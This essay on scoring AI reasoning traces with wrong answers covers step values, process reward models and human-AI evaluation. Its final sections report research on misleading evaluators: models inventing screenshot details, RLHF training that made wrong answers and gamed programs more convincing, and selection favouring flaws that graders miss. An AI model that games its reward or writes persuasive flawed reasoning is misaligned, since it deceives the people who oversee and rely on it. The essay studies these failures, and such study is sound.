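The partial-credit scores are high for work that mostly fails. The model that was asked once completed 11 proofs. Even if each of those scored 100, its other 40 attempts averaged about 48. Unfinished proofs therefore average roughly half marks under this rubric, and someone who saw only the overall average of 59.3 might not guess that four attempts in five had failed.

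### How much a step raises the chance of success

A rubric needs a person to say which steps matter. The alternative is to estimate it by experiment. Stop a trace after step t, have a model finish the solution N times from there, and count how many of these continuations reach the correct answer. If K_t of them do, then K_t/N estimates the chance of success from that point. The value of step t is the change it makes to that chance:

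value of step t = K_t/N − K_{t−1}/N.

K₀ is the number of successes when the model starts from the question alone. A step has positive value if it makes success more likely and zero value if it doesn't change the chance of success.

The table below uses invented percentages to show how this might work for the counting problem. The numbers in brackets are the value of each step in percentage points.

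| Chance of success | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bare question | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After step 1 | 62% (+2) | 62% (+2) | 70% (+10) |
| After step 2 | 65% (+3) | 65% (+3) | 80% (+10) |
| After step 3 | 90% (+25) | 0% (−65) | 100% (+20) |
| After step 4 | 15% (−75) | | |
| After step 5 | 0% (−15) | | |

Subtracting the overlap gets far more credit than the two routine counts, and nobody has to write a rubric. Padding gets almost no credit, because dividing 1000 by 3 in two steps instead of one hardly changes the chance of success. The method also finds Trace A's mistake. After step 4, the chance of success is still 15% in this example, because the model sometimes rechecks the division.

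Adding up the values for a whole trace, however, gives only the last chance minus the first, because the chances in between cancel out. Traces A and B both total −60 points and Trace C totals +40, the same result as scoring only the outcome. To give partial credit, a scorer has to use something other than the total, such as the highest chance that a trace reaches. Trace A rises 30 points above the starting chance before it goes wrong, and Trace B rises only 5.

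Another difficulty is that an invalid step can have a positive value, because step value measures whether a step leads towards the answer in the key. The unjustified rounding in Trace C has a value of +20 because it happens to produce the right answer.

The estimates are also noisy. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning from images, gives a standard bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − η, the estimate is within

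√(ln(2/η) / 2N)

of the true chance. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05. Eight continuations then guarantee only that the estimate is within 0.48, which is almost useless, and 100 bring the margin down to 0.14. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 continuations. Trace A has five points that need an estimate, counting the bare question and leaving out the end, so scoring it that precisely would take 3,690 attempts at finishing the solution. This is a worst-case guarantee and the typical error is smaller, but a step's value is the difference between two estimates, and both contain errors.

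The result also depends on which model writes the continuations. A very strong model would solve the counting problem from any starting point and could recover from most mistakes, so nearly every step would have a value close to zero. If no continuation succeeds, every step has a value of exactly zero. That would probably have happened on First Proof's Problem 4, which no system solved in June. On the hardest problems, step value therefore has the same weakness as outcome scoring, but a rubric based on a human proof can still distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

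### Process reward models

Running thousands of continuations for every trace in a training run is impractical, so developers instead train a process reward model, which reads a trace and predicts a score for each step. They first trained these models on human labels. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a large collection of judgements on whether individual steps were correct in solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. These labels are expensive because someone who understands the mathematics has to read every step.

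Sampling offered a way to avoid the expense. According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2024) used the share of successful continuations as the reward for a step. Setlur and colleagues (2024) added a second term, the step value described above, which measures how much the step improves a separate reference model's chances of success.

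Sampled labels are noisy. With eight continuations and a true chance of success of one half, the estimate will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that the usual training method treats this estimate as the true chance, so the reward model may learn the noise. The paper proposes training on the count itself, K successes out of N trials, so that the model can learn how reliable the estimate is.

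Xie and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that a model that predicts future success no longer judges whether a step is correct, and that a system in training can exploit the model's errors. They went back to judging each step on its own merits, but used a general-purpose AI model instead of human labellers. This grader is much larger than the model in training and is given a correct solution. It reads each trace four times, and in one version a step counts as wrong only if the grader marks it wrong all four times. This takes less computation than sampling continuations after every step, but the results depend on how reliably the grader judges steps, which is a separate question.

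### Training on wrong traces

If wrong traces contain sound steps, a model trained on them should improve. Two studies from 2025 tested this using solutions that ended in wrong answers.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Du, Kisačanin and colleagues had a reasoning model write 512 solutions to each of 50 competition problems. They trained one copy of another model on 50 solutions with correct answers and a second copy on 50 solutions with wrong answers. Both copies then attempted 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, 64 times each. The copy trained on solutions with wrong answers averaged 21.2%, and the other averaged 19.3%. Both scored 33.6% when each was graded on its most common answer to each problem. A much larger model without this training averaged 11.7%.

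The two-point difference is no reason to prefer wrong solutions, since other sets of 50 examples in the same study gave averages from 18.7% to 23.3%. It is also unclear what the models learned. Du and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions contained valid steps, but they did not check. When they trained the model on four versions of 50 detailed solutions by experienced human problem-solvers, it averaged only 4% to 6%, so correct steps were evidently not enough. Perhaps the model mainly learned a way of working, such as trying an idea and checking it, which a solution can demonstrate whether or not its final answer is right.

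In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a model with 27 billion parameters write solutions, sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, and trained smaller models on each group. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a small model scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% with the larger model's correct-answer solutions and 40% with its wrong-answer solutions. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 17%, 23% and 19%.

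Training on wrong solutions gave much worse results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Three small models scored between 34% and 38% after training on correct solutions, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations, so models may learn less from a nearly correct solution.

The researchers themselves also read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers from each of two models. Of those with wrong answers, six from one model and seven from the other had only minor problems. Of those with correct answers, four from one model and two from the other were fundamentally flawed. The sample is small, but it suggests that Traces A and C both have many real counterparts.

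Chandra and colleagues take seriously a rival explanation, that small models may learn more easily from text that resembles their own, whatever its quality. Style clearly matters, because when the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrased the human solutions without changing the mathematics, a model trained on the paraphrases improved from 30% to 37% on MATH, ahead of one trained on AI solutions with correct answers.

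That explanation is incomplete, though. In another experiment, the researchers asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had correct answers. The small model predicted both kinds about equally well at the start of training, so their style was probably similar. Its score on MATH was 12% before training. After training, it scored 23% with no flawed solutions in the mix, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, so they were far more useful than the completely flawed ones. This is the best evidence in either study that the sound steps in wrong solutions are useful.

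In both studies, the wrong traces helped a model rather than a person. Training uses dozens or thousands of solutions at once, so it may reinforce the methods they share while scattered errors have little effect. Someone with a question usually reads one trace and may come away believing that the answer is 466. These results support using wrong traces as training data, but they are weak evidence that wrong traces help people.

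### When the mistake comes early

The argument for crediting steps works best for traces like A, which follow a good method until a late slip. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) reports a very different pattern. Players solve its 125 visual puzzles by clicking and dragging in a web browser, for example by moving vehicles until a red car can leave. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

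The researchers then studied 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models, whose full reasoning they could read. They traced each failure to one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts, and one of the researchers, who checked 50 of them, agreed with 92% of the labels. In 68% of the failures, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, when the model had typically written only 18% of its reasoning, so most of the text rested on a mistake.

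The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of the failures but had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution or most of it, and in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, the model calculated the right cell and stated it as the conclusion, then submitted its earlier choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

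These figures cover only the 293 failures. They exclude any attempt in which the model corrected an early mistake and solved the puzzle, so they do not show how often models recover. The puzzles also require reading an image correctly, and a model that misreads a screenshot may behave differently from one that makes an algebra mistake.

Even so, the results are a problem for some ways of giving credit. A trace of twenty steps might misread the screen in step 1 and then reason correctly from the misreading. A grader that excuses inherited errors, as was done for Trace A, would give it 19 out of 20, even though it reasons about a different puzzle from the one on the screen. A grader that doesn't excuse them would give it zero if every later step depends on the first.

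Many of the later steps were also worse than inherited errors. In 74% of the failures, the model reported a detail that was not in the screenshot, which made its belief look better supported. A grader who read only the text could not tell that the detail was invented. Invented details were more common when the reasoning was longer, appearing in 58% of the shortest quarter of each model's failed attempts and 85% of the longest quarter.

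The 36 attempts in which the model found the right solution and then rejected it are the hardest to score. A rubric could reasonably give them marks because they contain the solution. But anyone who reads to the end will see the model reject it, and 31 of the attempts also contain an invented observation.

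## The view that credit should follow measured benefit to people

People who want credit to follow measured benefit would give a trace to readers and test how well they do with it, because a rubric score does not measure whether the trace helps anyone. They judge an assistant by what its users achieve with it. On this view, the rounding error in Trace A hardly matters if readers correct it, and the trace's sound method is worth little if readers just copy its answer of 466.

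*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. It argues that benchmarks direct research, so testing systems without people pushes developers towards replacing people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. It proposes measuring a team's accuracy and speed, what people learn, whether they rely on the AI when they should, and how well the team recovers from mistakes. It notes that some safety tests already evaluate a person with an AI, such as those that check whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon. It still supports testing systems alone where that makes sense, as with self-driving cars.

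Practice has not caught up with the proposals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt is a fellow, was still preparing its own centaur evaluations in mid-2026. One working example is *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark whose tasks are too loosely specified for a model to solve alone and too tedious for a person to do by hand. Its tasks will probably need replacing as models improve.

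In a declaration published on 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal made a related complaint about outcome scoring. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the declaration. The medallists accept that AI models can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026). A famous problem mattered because whoever solved it had usually found a new method. According to a Chinese news report, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), the medallists also say that teachers set problems partly to develop students' abilities.

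The medallists worry about correct answers that bring little understanding and do not ask for credit for wrong ones, so their argument supports only the premise that correctness does not determine a result's value to people. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that premise in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He replies that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that many mathematicians may need to work together to interpret an AI's proof. If so, the benefit of a proof may take years to appear.

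### Asking people whether an answer helped

The simplest way to find out whether an answer helped someone is to ask them. Collins, Jiang and colleagues did this in April 2023 with a platform called CheckMate (*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, 2023). They recruited unpaid volunteers, largely through universities, and received 25 entries from participants who ranged from undergraduates to professors. The researchers kept no identifiers, so one person may have made more than one entry.

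Each participant chose one of six topics, such as topology or number theory, and tried to prove statements with help from an AI. The 54 problems, nine for each topic, came from ProofWiki, an online collection of undergraduate-level mathematics. Participants worked with three OpenAI models, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on a different problem each time and without knowing which model was answering. They could have up to 20 exchanges on a problem. Afterwards they rated every response on two scales:

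- Correctness ran from 1 (completely incorrect or nonsensical) to 6 (completely correct), with 0 for a response that contained no mathematics.
- Helpfulness ran from 0 (actively harmful) to 6 (definitely helpful), with 3 for a response that was unlikely to help or hurt.

The study collected 261 interactions. Among responses that contained mathematics, the correlation between the correctness and helpfulness ratings was 0.83, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a perfect straight line. Squaring 0.83 gives 0.69, so correctness statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in helpfulness.

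Some responses broke the pattern. One from GPT-4 scored 2 for correctness (several critical errors) but 4 for helpfulness (somewhat helpful). It had the structure of a correct proof and used the rank–nullity theorem, a standard linear algebra result that is useful here if applied properly. Others were correct but not very helpful, often because they were too long. When one participant asked how to find a particular polynomial, GPT-4 gave a general four-step recipe and then asked for more information. Another participant asked for hints, got poor ones and had to request a full solution, which would have left a student nothing to work out.

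CheckMate shows that mathematicians sometimes see value in a wrong answer, but it did not measure that value. Participants rated how much a response would help "someone" solve the problem, and those who already knew the solution had to imagine an undergraduate seeing the problem for the first time. Nobody tried the same problems without AI for comparison. The same person also rated both correctness and helpfulness, so a good general impression could have raised both ratings.

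Participants also missed errors. Some who doubted they could solve a problem themselves gave full marks for correctness to a wrong response, including one that got the degree of a polynomial wrong. Another participant recalled accepting a model's false claim about approximating numbers by fractions and noticing the mistake only in the final review. A reader who has not noticed an error may well call the response helpful. Ratings can also differ from results in other settings. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that, in a cooperative game, an AI's score with other AIs predicted human partners' ratings of it better than its score with those partners did.

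The models in CheckMate are now far out of date. GPT-4 struggled with school algebra, while the best systems now prove unpublished research results. But even with better models, it is hard to judge how much a response has helped.

### Measuring the benefit of a wrong answer

Benefit over no AI depends on results, not opinions. To decide whether wrong answers deserve credit, we need the benefit on the items that the AI gets wrong:

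benefit when wrong = share of people right with the AI's output − share right with no AI.

Both shares must come from the same items, because questions that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Suppose people would get 40% of the items with wrong traces right unaided, and get 45% right after reading the traces. The traces were slightly useful, but they would look very harmful if the 45% were compared with the 70% that people get right unaided on the whole test.

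An experimenter can therefore run the AI first, keep the items it gets wrong and randomly assign people to one of three conditions on each item:

- no AI
- the AI's final answer alone
- the final answer with the reasoning.

Each person should see an item only once, since a second attempt is easier than a first, but they can still work under all three conditions on different items. The results in the table are invented.

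| Condition | People who answer correctly | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | |
| Wrong answer alone | 25% | −15 points |
| Wrong answer with reasoning | 45% | +5 points |

The wrong answer alone loses 15 points because it misleads some people who would otherwise have been right. Adding the reasoning gains 20 points, perhaps because it helps readers find the mistake or gives them a useful method. The benefit of the whole output is −15 + 20 = +5 points.

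Without the no-AI group, the reasoning would appear to raise accuracy by 20 points, although 15 of those only offset the harm done by the wrong answer. If the reasoning had raised accuracy from 25% to 35%, it would still seem to help, but people would have done better without the AI. If the experimenter left out the answer-alone group instead, they would see a gain of 5 points but could not tell whether it came from the reasoning. Perhaps the wrong answer was so implausible that people thought harder and ignored the reasoning.

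The right figure for assigning credit depends on what someone is deciding. A developer who will show the answer anyway and is deciding whether to show the reasoning needs the 20, while a user deciding whether to consult the AI at all needs the 5. Testing the reasoning with the final answer removed would also be worthwhile, since people might do even better without seeing the wrong answer.

Small benefits take large experiments to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment needs about 1,530 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 25% and 45% takes only about 85. Both figures assume independent answers, so an experimenter who collects several from each person needs more. An average can also hide harm. A gain of 5 points could mean that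 the trace helped 5 people in 100 and misled nobody, or that it helped 15 and misled 10.

A trace may also affect how its reader does on the next problem. Trace C would probably raise scores on the counting problem, but a reader might learn its unjustified rounding. A follow-up question answered without AI could check this. One such question is how many integers from 1 to 23 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10. Someone who has learned the method in Trace B or Trace C will say 11, in Trace C's case because 23 × 7/15 is 10.73, which rounds up to 11. Someone who copies Trace A's rounding will subtract 2 and say 9. A follow-up question also comes closer to measuring what the medallists want, which is for people to understand more afterwards.

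No experiment of this kind can run long enough to measure every benefit. A study of Kempe's readers in 1880 would have found the harm his proof did, but not how later mathematicians used it. Measured benefit is therefore a much better standard for an assistant that helps with today's task than for a research paper.

### Why a less accurate system can be the better assistant

Suppose assistant X is right on 80% of items and assistant Y on 70%. When either is right, people do 40 percentage points better than with no AI. When X is wrong, they do 20 points worse, because its mistakes are hard to spot. When Y is wrong, they do 10 points better, because its traces usually contain a usable method and make the doubtful step easy to find.

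| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items right | 80% | 70% |
| Benefit when right | +40 points | +40 points |
| Benefit when wrong | −20 points | +10 points |
| Average benefit | 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 = +28 points | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = +31 points |

X leads by 10 points on outcome scoring, but Y leads by 3 on measured benefit. Y would remain the better assistant until its accuracy fell to 60%, and X would need 85% accuracy to match it. Y's advantage depends on people reading the traces. Someone who repeats the AI's answers without reading the traces will be right 80% of the time with X and 70% with Y.

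Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, found a similar reversal in a formal model. They compare it to tennis, where the best singles player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. In their model, an AI recommends one of two options and states its confidence. The user either accepts the recommendation or solves the task alone, which costs λ in time and effort. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the AI's confidence is h and the user working alone is right with probability a, the expected values are

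accept: h − (1 − h)β

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ.

Accepting the AI's recommendation is at least as good as ignoring it when h ≥ a − λ/(1 + β), where h is the AI's confidence and a is the user's accuracy. In the main experiments, the user never errs (a = 1), β is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the user accepts when the AI's confidence is at least 75%. Below that, the user ignores the recommendation and gets 0.5 whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

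This can reverse the ranking of two systems, as in a hypothetical set of 100 cases. The first system is confident on 50 cases and gets them all right. It is unsure on the other 50 and gets 35 right. Its accuracy is 85%, and the team scores 50 + 50 × 0.5 = 75. The second system is confident on 70 cases and gets 69 right. It is unsure on the other 30 and gets 15 right. Its accuracy is 84%, but the team scores 69 − 1 + 30 × 0.5 = 83 because the user has to solve fewer cases.

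Bansal and colleagues compared systems trained to maximise the team's expected score with systems trained, as usual, for accuracy. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the effect, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's expected score rose from 0.52 to just over 0.6. The expected score also rose in most of their other tests.

The results were worse when the researchers scored the actual decisions instead of using the AI's stated confidence. The human-AI team's score fell on all four real datasets, which concerned loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, with both types of model they trained. On the credit-risk data, the simple classifier learned to report low confidence in every case, which left every decision to the user. The users were simulated, and they always followed the 75% rule and trusted the stated confidence. The paper shows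 that a less accurate AI can be the better teammate, but it gives developers no dependable way to train one.

The recommendations in this model also contain no reasoning. A wrong recommendation does no harm if the user ignores it because of its low confidence, much as a reader can safely set aside the unsolved part of a result presented as partial. Assistant Y's mistakes, by contrast, benefit people, who learn something useful from them.

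### What the reader already knows

A trace can only help with something its reader does not already know. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express this as the value of information, which is how much someone could reduce their expected loss by using a piece of information perfectly. If H is what the reader knows and A is the AI's output, the output's value to that reader is

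v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

This is the value of the trace and the reader's existing knowledge together, minus the value of that knowledge alone. Someone who has worked out that there are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5 gains nothing from Trace B, but could learn from Trace A to subtract the overlap.

By this measure, a wrong answer can be valuable and can never be worth less than nothing, since a perfect reader could always ignore it. Real readers are not perfect, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for how people actually use the output:

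actual benefit = v(A | H) − penalty.

The AI makes people worse off when the penalty is the larger of the two. One source of the penalty is treating the AI's answer as independent evidence when it is not. Suppose a reader adds 333 and 200, gets 533 and then sees the same total in Trace B. The trace contains the same mistake the reader made, so it adds no information, but the agreement makes the reader more confident in a wrong answer. In Amin and colleagues' model, a weak AI can harm people in this way when its information overlaps moderately with theirs, and helps only once it is good enough.

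Guo, Wu and colleagues estimate this kind of value from data in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). They predict the truth from people's decisions alone, then from those decisions together with the AI's output, and calculate how much the second prediction would improve the payoff. They tested this on 421 people, who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised from the participants, so it had more to add to their estimates.

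That AI reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny, even though the researchers designed the task to produce one. Everyone guessed unaided first, so some of the improvement with both AIs may have come from guessing a second time.

The model in Amin and colleagues' paper also points to an objection. If AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than a person using it. Benefit to the user then matters less for any task that people can hand over to the AI. It still matters for tasks that people have to understand or take responsibility for, and for tasks where users can recognise and correct enough of the AI's mistakes to do better than the AI would alone.

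### Using a model in place of the reader

Experiments with people are slow. Collecting 261 interactions with CheckMate took two and a half weeks, and comparing several versions of a system would take far longer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing platforms and recruiting participants through crowdsourcing, but that is still too slow for someone who wants to score thousands of traces a day. A faster method is to give the trace to another model and test whether it helps that model solve the problem.

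Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use this method in a training system called TraceLift. One model, the planner, writes the reasoning. Another, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the final answer or program. Training changes only the planner. To score a trace, the executor attempts the problem several times with it and several times without it:

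uplift = success rate with the trace − success rate without it.

This is benefit over no AI with a model as the reader. A third model scores the quality of the trace from 0 to 1, having learned from examples marked with a rubric. The planner's reward is then

0.5 × (1 if the executor succeeds, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

Suppose the executor succeeds in 4 attempts out of 10 without a trace and 7 out of 10 with it. The uplift is 0.3, and if the quality score is 0.8, the second part of the reward is 0.12. If the trace instead reduces the successes to 1 out of 10, that part becomes −0.12. With a quality score of 0.2, the same drop would give −0.03. The formula therefore penalises a harmful trace more if it looks good, which should appeal to anyone worried about persuasive mistakes.

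Han and colleagues compared TraceLift with training that rewarded only the executor's success, using three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. TraceLift raised average success by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on four programming benchmarks and by 0.8 to 4.5 points on four mathematics benchmarks. Because TraceLift uses both the quality score and the uplift, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

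No people read the traces in these tests, and a person may need different things from a trace than a model does. The executor came from the same family of models as the planner, so a trace might help it through shorthand that a person would find useless. A model can also process all of a long trace, while a person might get bored or skip to the end. As with step values, an executor that already solves the problem every time would score every harmless trace at zero, including one that could teach a schoolchild inclusion–exclusion. Training leaves the executor unchanged, so the tests can't show whether reading a trace would help someone do better on the next problem.

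TraceLift also has no answer-alone condition. In the invented experiment above, the wrong answer by itself lowered people's scores by 15 points, and a model might accept that answer much more or much less often than people do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that models imitating people probably understate human biases, fatigue and individual differences. They would use such models for quick comparisons during development and real participants for systems close to release.

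Before relying on a model to stand in for people, a developer could run the three-condition experiment on a few hundred wrong traces and check whether the traces that help the model also help people. The developer would need to repeat the check after training, because a planner rewarded for helping one executor may learn to write traces that help only that executor.

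## The view that such credit rewards persuasive mistakes

Trace B reaches 533 because it never subtracts the overlap between its two counts. Suppose it also contained this sentence: "Neither list repeats a number, so adding the totals counts every number once." The first half is true, but the second half doesn't follow, because 15 is in both lists. The added sentence doesn't improve the mathematics, but the trace now seems to address double counting, so a hurried grader might give it a mark for that, and a reader who was about to object might let the error pass.

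Opponents of credit for wrong answers argue that readers miss many flaws in reasoning, and that training a model on a score favours the flaws the scorer misses. If both claims are true, partial credit will make wrong answers harder to recognise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that if process reward models reward plausible steps instead of valid ones, a model may learn to "sound correct while becoming less reliable".

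### How selection favours hidden flaws

Imagine that a model can't solve some hard problem and writes four kinds of wrong answer to it, equally often. Each answer has ten steps, and a grader gives one mark for every step in which it notices no flaw. If f steps are flawed and the grader notices each flaw with probability d, the expected score is

10 − f × d.

Halving the chance of noticing each flaw therefore raises the score exactly as much as halving the number of flaws. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its expected score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

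| Kind of wrong answer | Flawed steps | Chance of noticing each flaw | Expected score | Share at the start | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flaws, hidden | 2 | 10% | 9.8 | 25% | 55% |
| Many flaws, hidden | 6 | 10% | 9.4 | 25% | 36% |
| Few flaws, obvious | 2 | 90% | 8.2 | 25% | 9% |
| Many flaws, obvious | 6 | 90% | 4.6 | 25% | under 0.1% |

The average score rises from 8.0 to 9.5. Part of that improvement is real, since the average number of flawed steps falls from 4.0 to 3.4. But the number of flaws the grader misses rises from 2.0 to 3.0. A reader with the same blind spots would accept more false steps after training, even though the traces contain fewer. Outcome scoring would give all four kinds zero, so it would favour none of them.

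With many more rounds, answers with two hidden flaws would replace the others, and the number of missed flaws would fall to 1.8, slightly below where it started. That assumes the model can write such answers as easily as the others, but on a problem it can't solve, hiding a flaw may be much easier than removing one. The example also assumes that graders and readers miss the same flaws, which they may not.

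### How often readers miss flaws

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 crowdworkers on moral judgements. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The 400 situations came from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers prepared two versions of each situation, one with a verdict that matched the label and one with the opposite verdict.

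The researchers left some of the traces clean and put one kind of flaw into each of the others: a missing step that the verdict depended on, a step rewritten to contradict the rest, or an added detail that was not in the picture. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | When the verdict matched the label | When it did not | Average trust |
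|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4% | 27% | 3.2 |
| Step left out | 39% | 31% | 48% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 51% | 78% | 2.2 |

Only 39% of participants appeared to notice the omissions, and that figure is probably too high, since 16% reported an error in clean traces. Average trust in the AI was about the same among participants who missed a flaw (3.1) as among those who read a clean trace (3.2), but it was 2.0 among those who noticed a flaw.

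A wrong verdict made participants more suspicious without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They reported every kind of flaw more often when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported errors in many more of the clean traces. With those false alarms subtracted, omissions raised the reporting rate by 27 percentage points when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong, while contradictions raised it by 51 and 55 points respectively. The higher reporting rates are therefore less reassuring than they look for anyone who wants to give credit to traces with wrong endings. In mathematics, some of the extra suspicion would be justified, because an argument for a false conclusion must contain an error somewhere.

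The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "possibly" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50% of hedged traces, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. These averages are too low to cover only flawed traces, so they seem to include clean ones, and part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The confident tone had its largest effect on omissions and hardly changed agreement or trust.

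AI graders also had trouble detecting omissions. Six models answered the same question about the same traces and caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half the clean traces. On this evidence, graders and readers do tend to miss the same kind of error, as the selection example assumed.

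These were moral judgements, and readers have better ways to check mathematics. Anyone who doubts the 67 in Trace A can divide 1000 by 15. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, so people who read a trace for some other purpose might miss even more of them.

Omissions are also a typical flaw in AI proofs, as in the June solutions to First Proof that skimmed the hardest steps. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) suggests that this happens because routine steps recur in a model's training data and new ideas do not. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes failed AI proofs of First Proof's February problems as long, well typeset and wrong in substance. The models gave no indication that they lacked a solution. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but a proof like that is hard to check, however rarely one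 occurs.

Long reasoning traces are also hard to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who each tried to find the errors in a trace and found it long and repetitive. Some could not connect conclusions to premises because the model kept going back to correct itself. They also had little to check the steps against except web searches and their own knowledge. Nine people are too few to show how common these problems are.

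The researchers then built a tool that marks suspected errors, and sixteen people tried it. One of them used it on a trace about a baseball statistic and noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps used the figure as fact, although nothing had confirmed it. Someone who read only the end of the trace would have missed the caveat.

An older experiment shows that wrong explanations can mislead people who cannot easily check them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether difficult factual claims were true. One group had no help, and another read explanations, including a verdict, from the version of ChatGPT available at the time. The explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when ChatGPT was wrong, the group with explanations was right 35% of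 the time, compared with 49% for the group with no help.

People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the explanation, so the verdict alone may account for some of the 14-point loss. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these claims, but people might not find the remaining mistakes any easier to spot.

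### Training on human approval

Training a model to win people's approval could teach it to write flaws that they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, developers usually collect people's ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then reward the language model for outputs that the reward model scores highly.

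In one task, models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. The researchers trained one model with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model built from general ratings of chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, a check similar to the one people had used in a pilot study.

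They then paid 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and ten students to judge programs within ten minutes. The evaluators did not know whether an output was produced before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
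| Questions, reward model built from chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests. During training, the models learned to satisfy an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and the same behaviour misled real people.

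After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test that a student wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58%, and its layout made the error easy to find, so it was less likely to mislead anyone.

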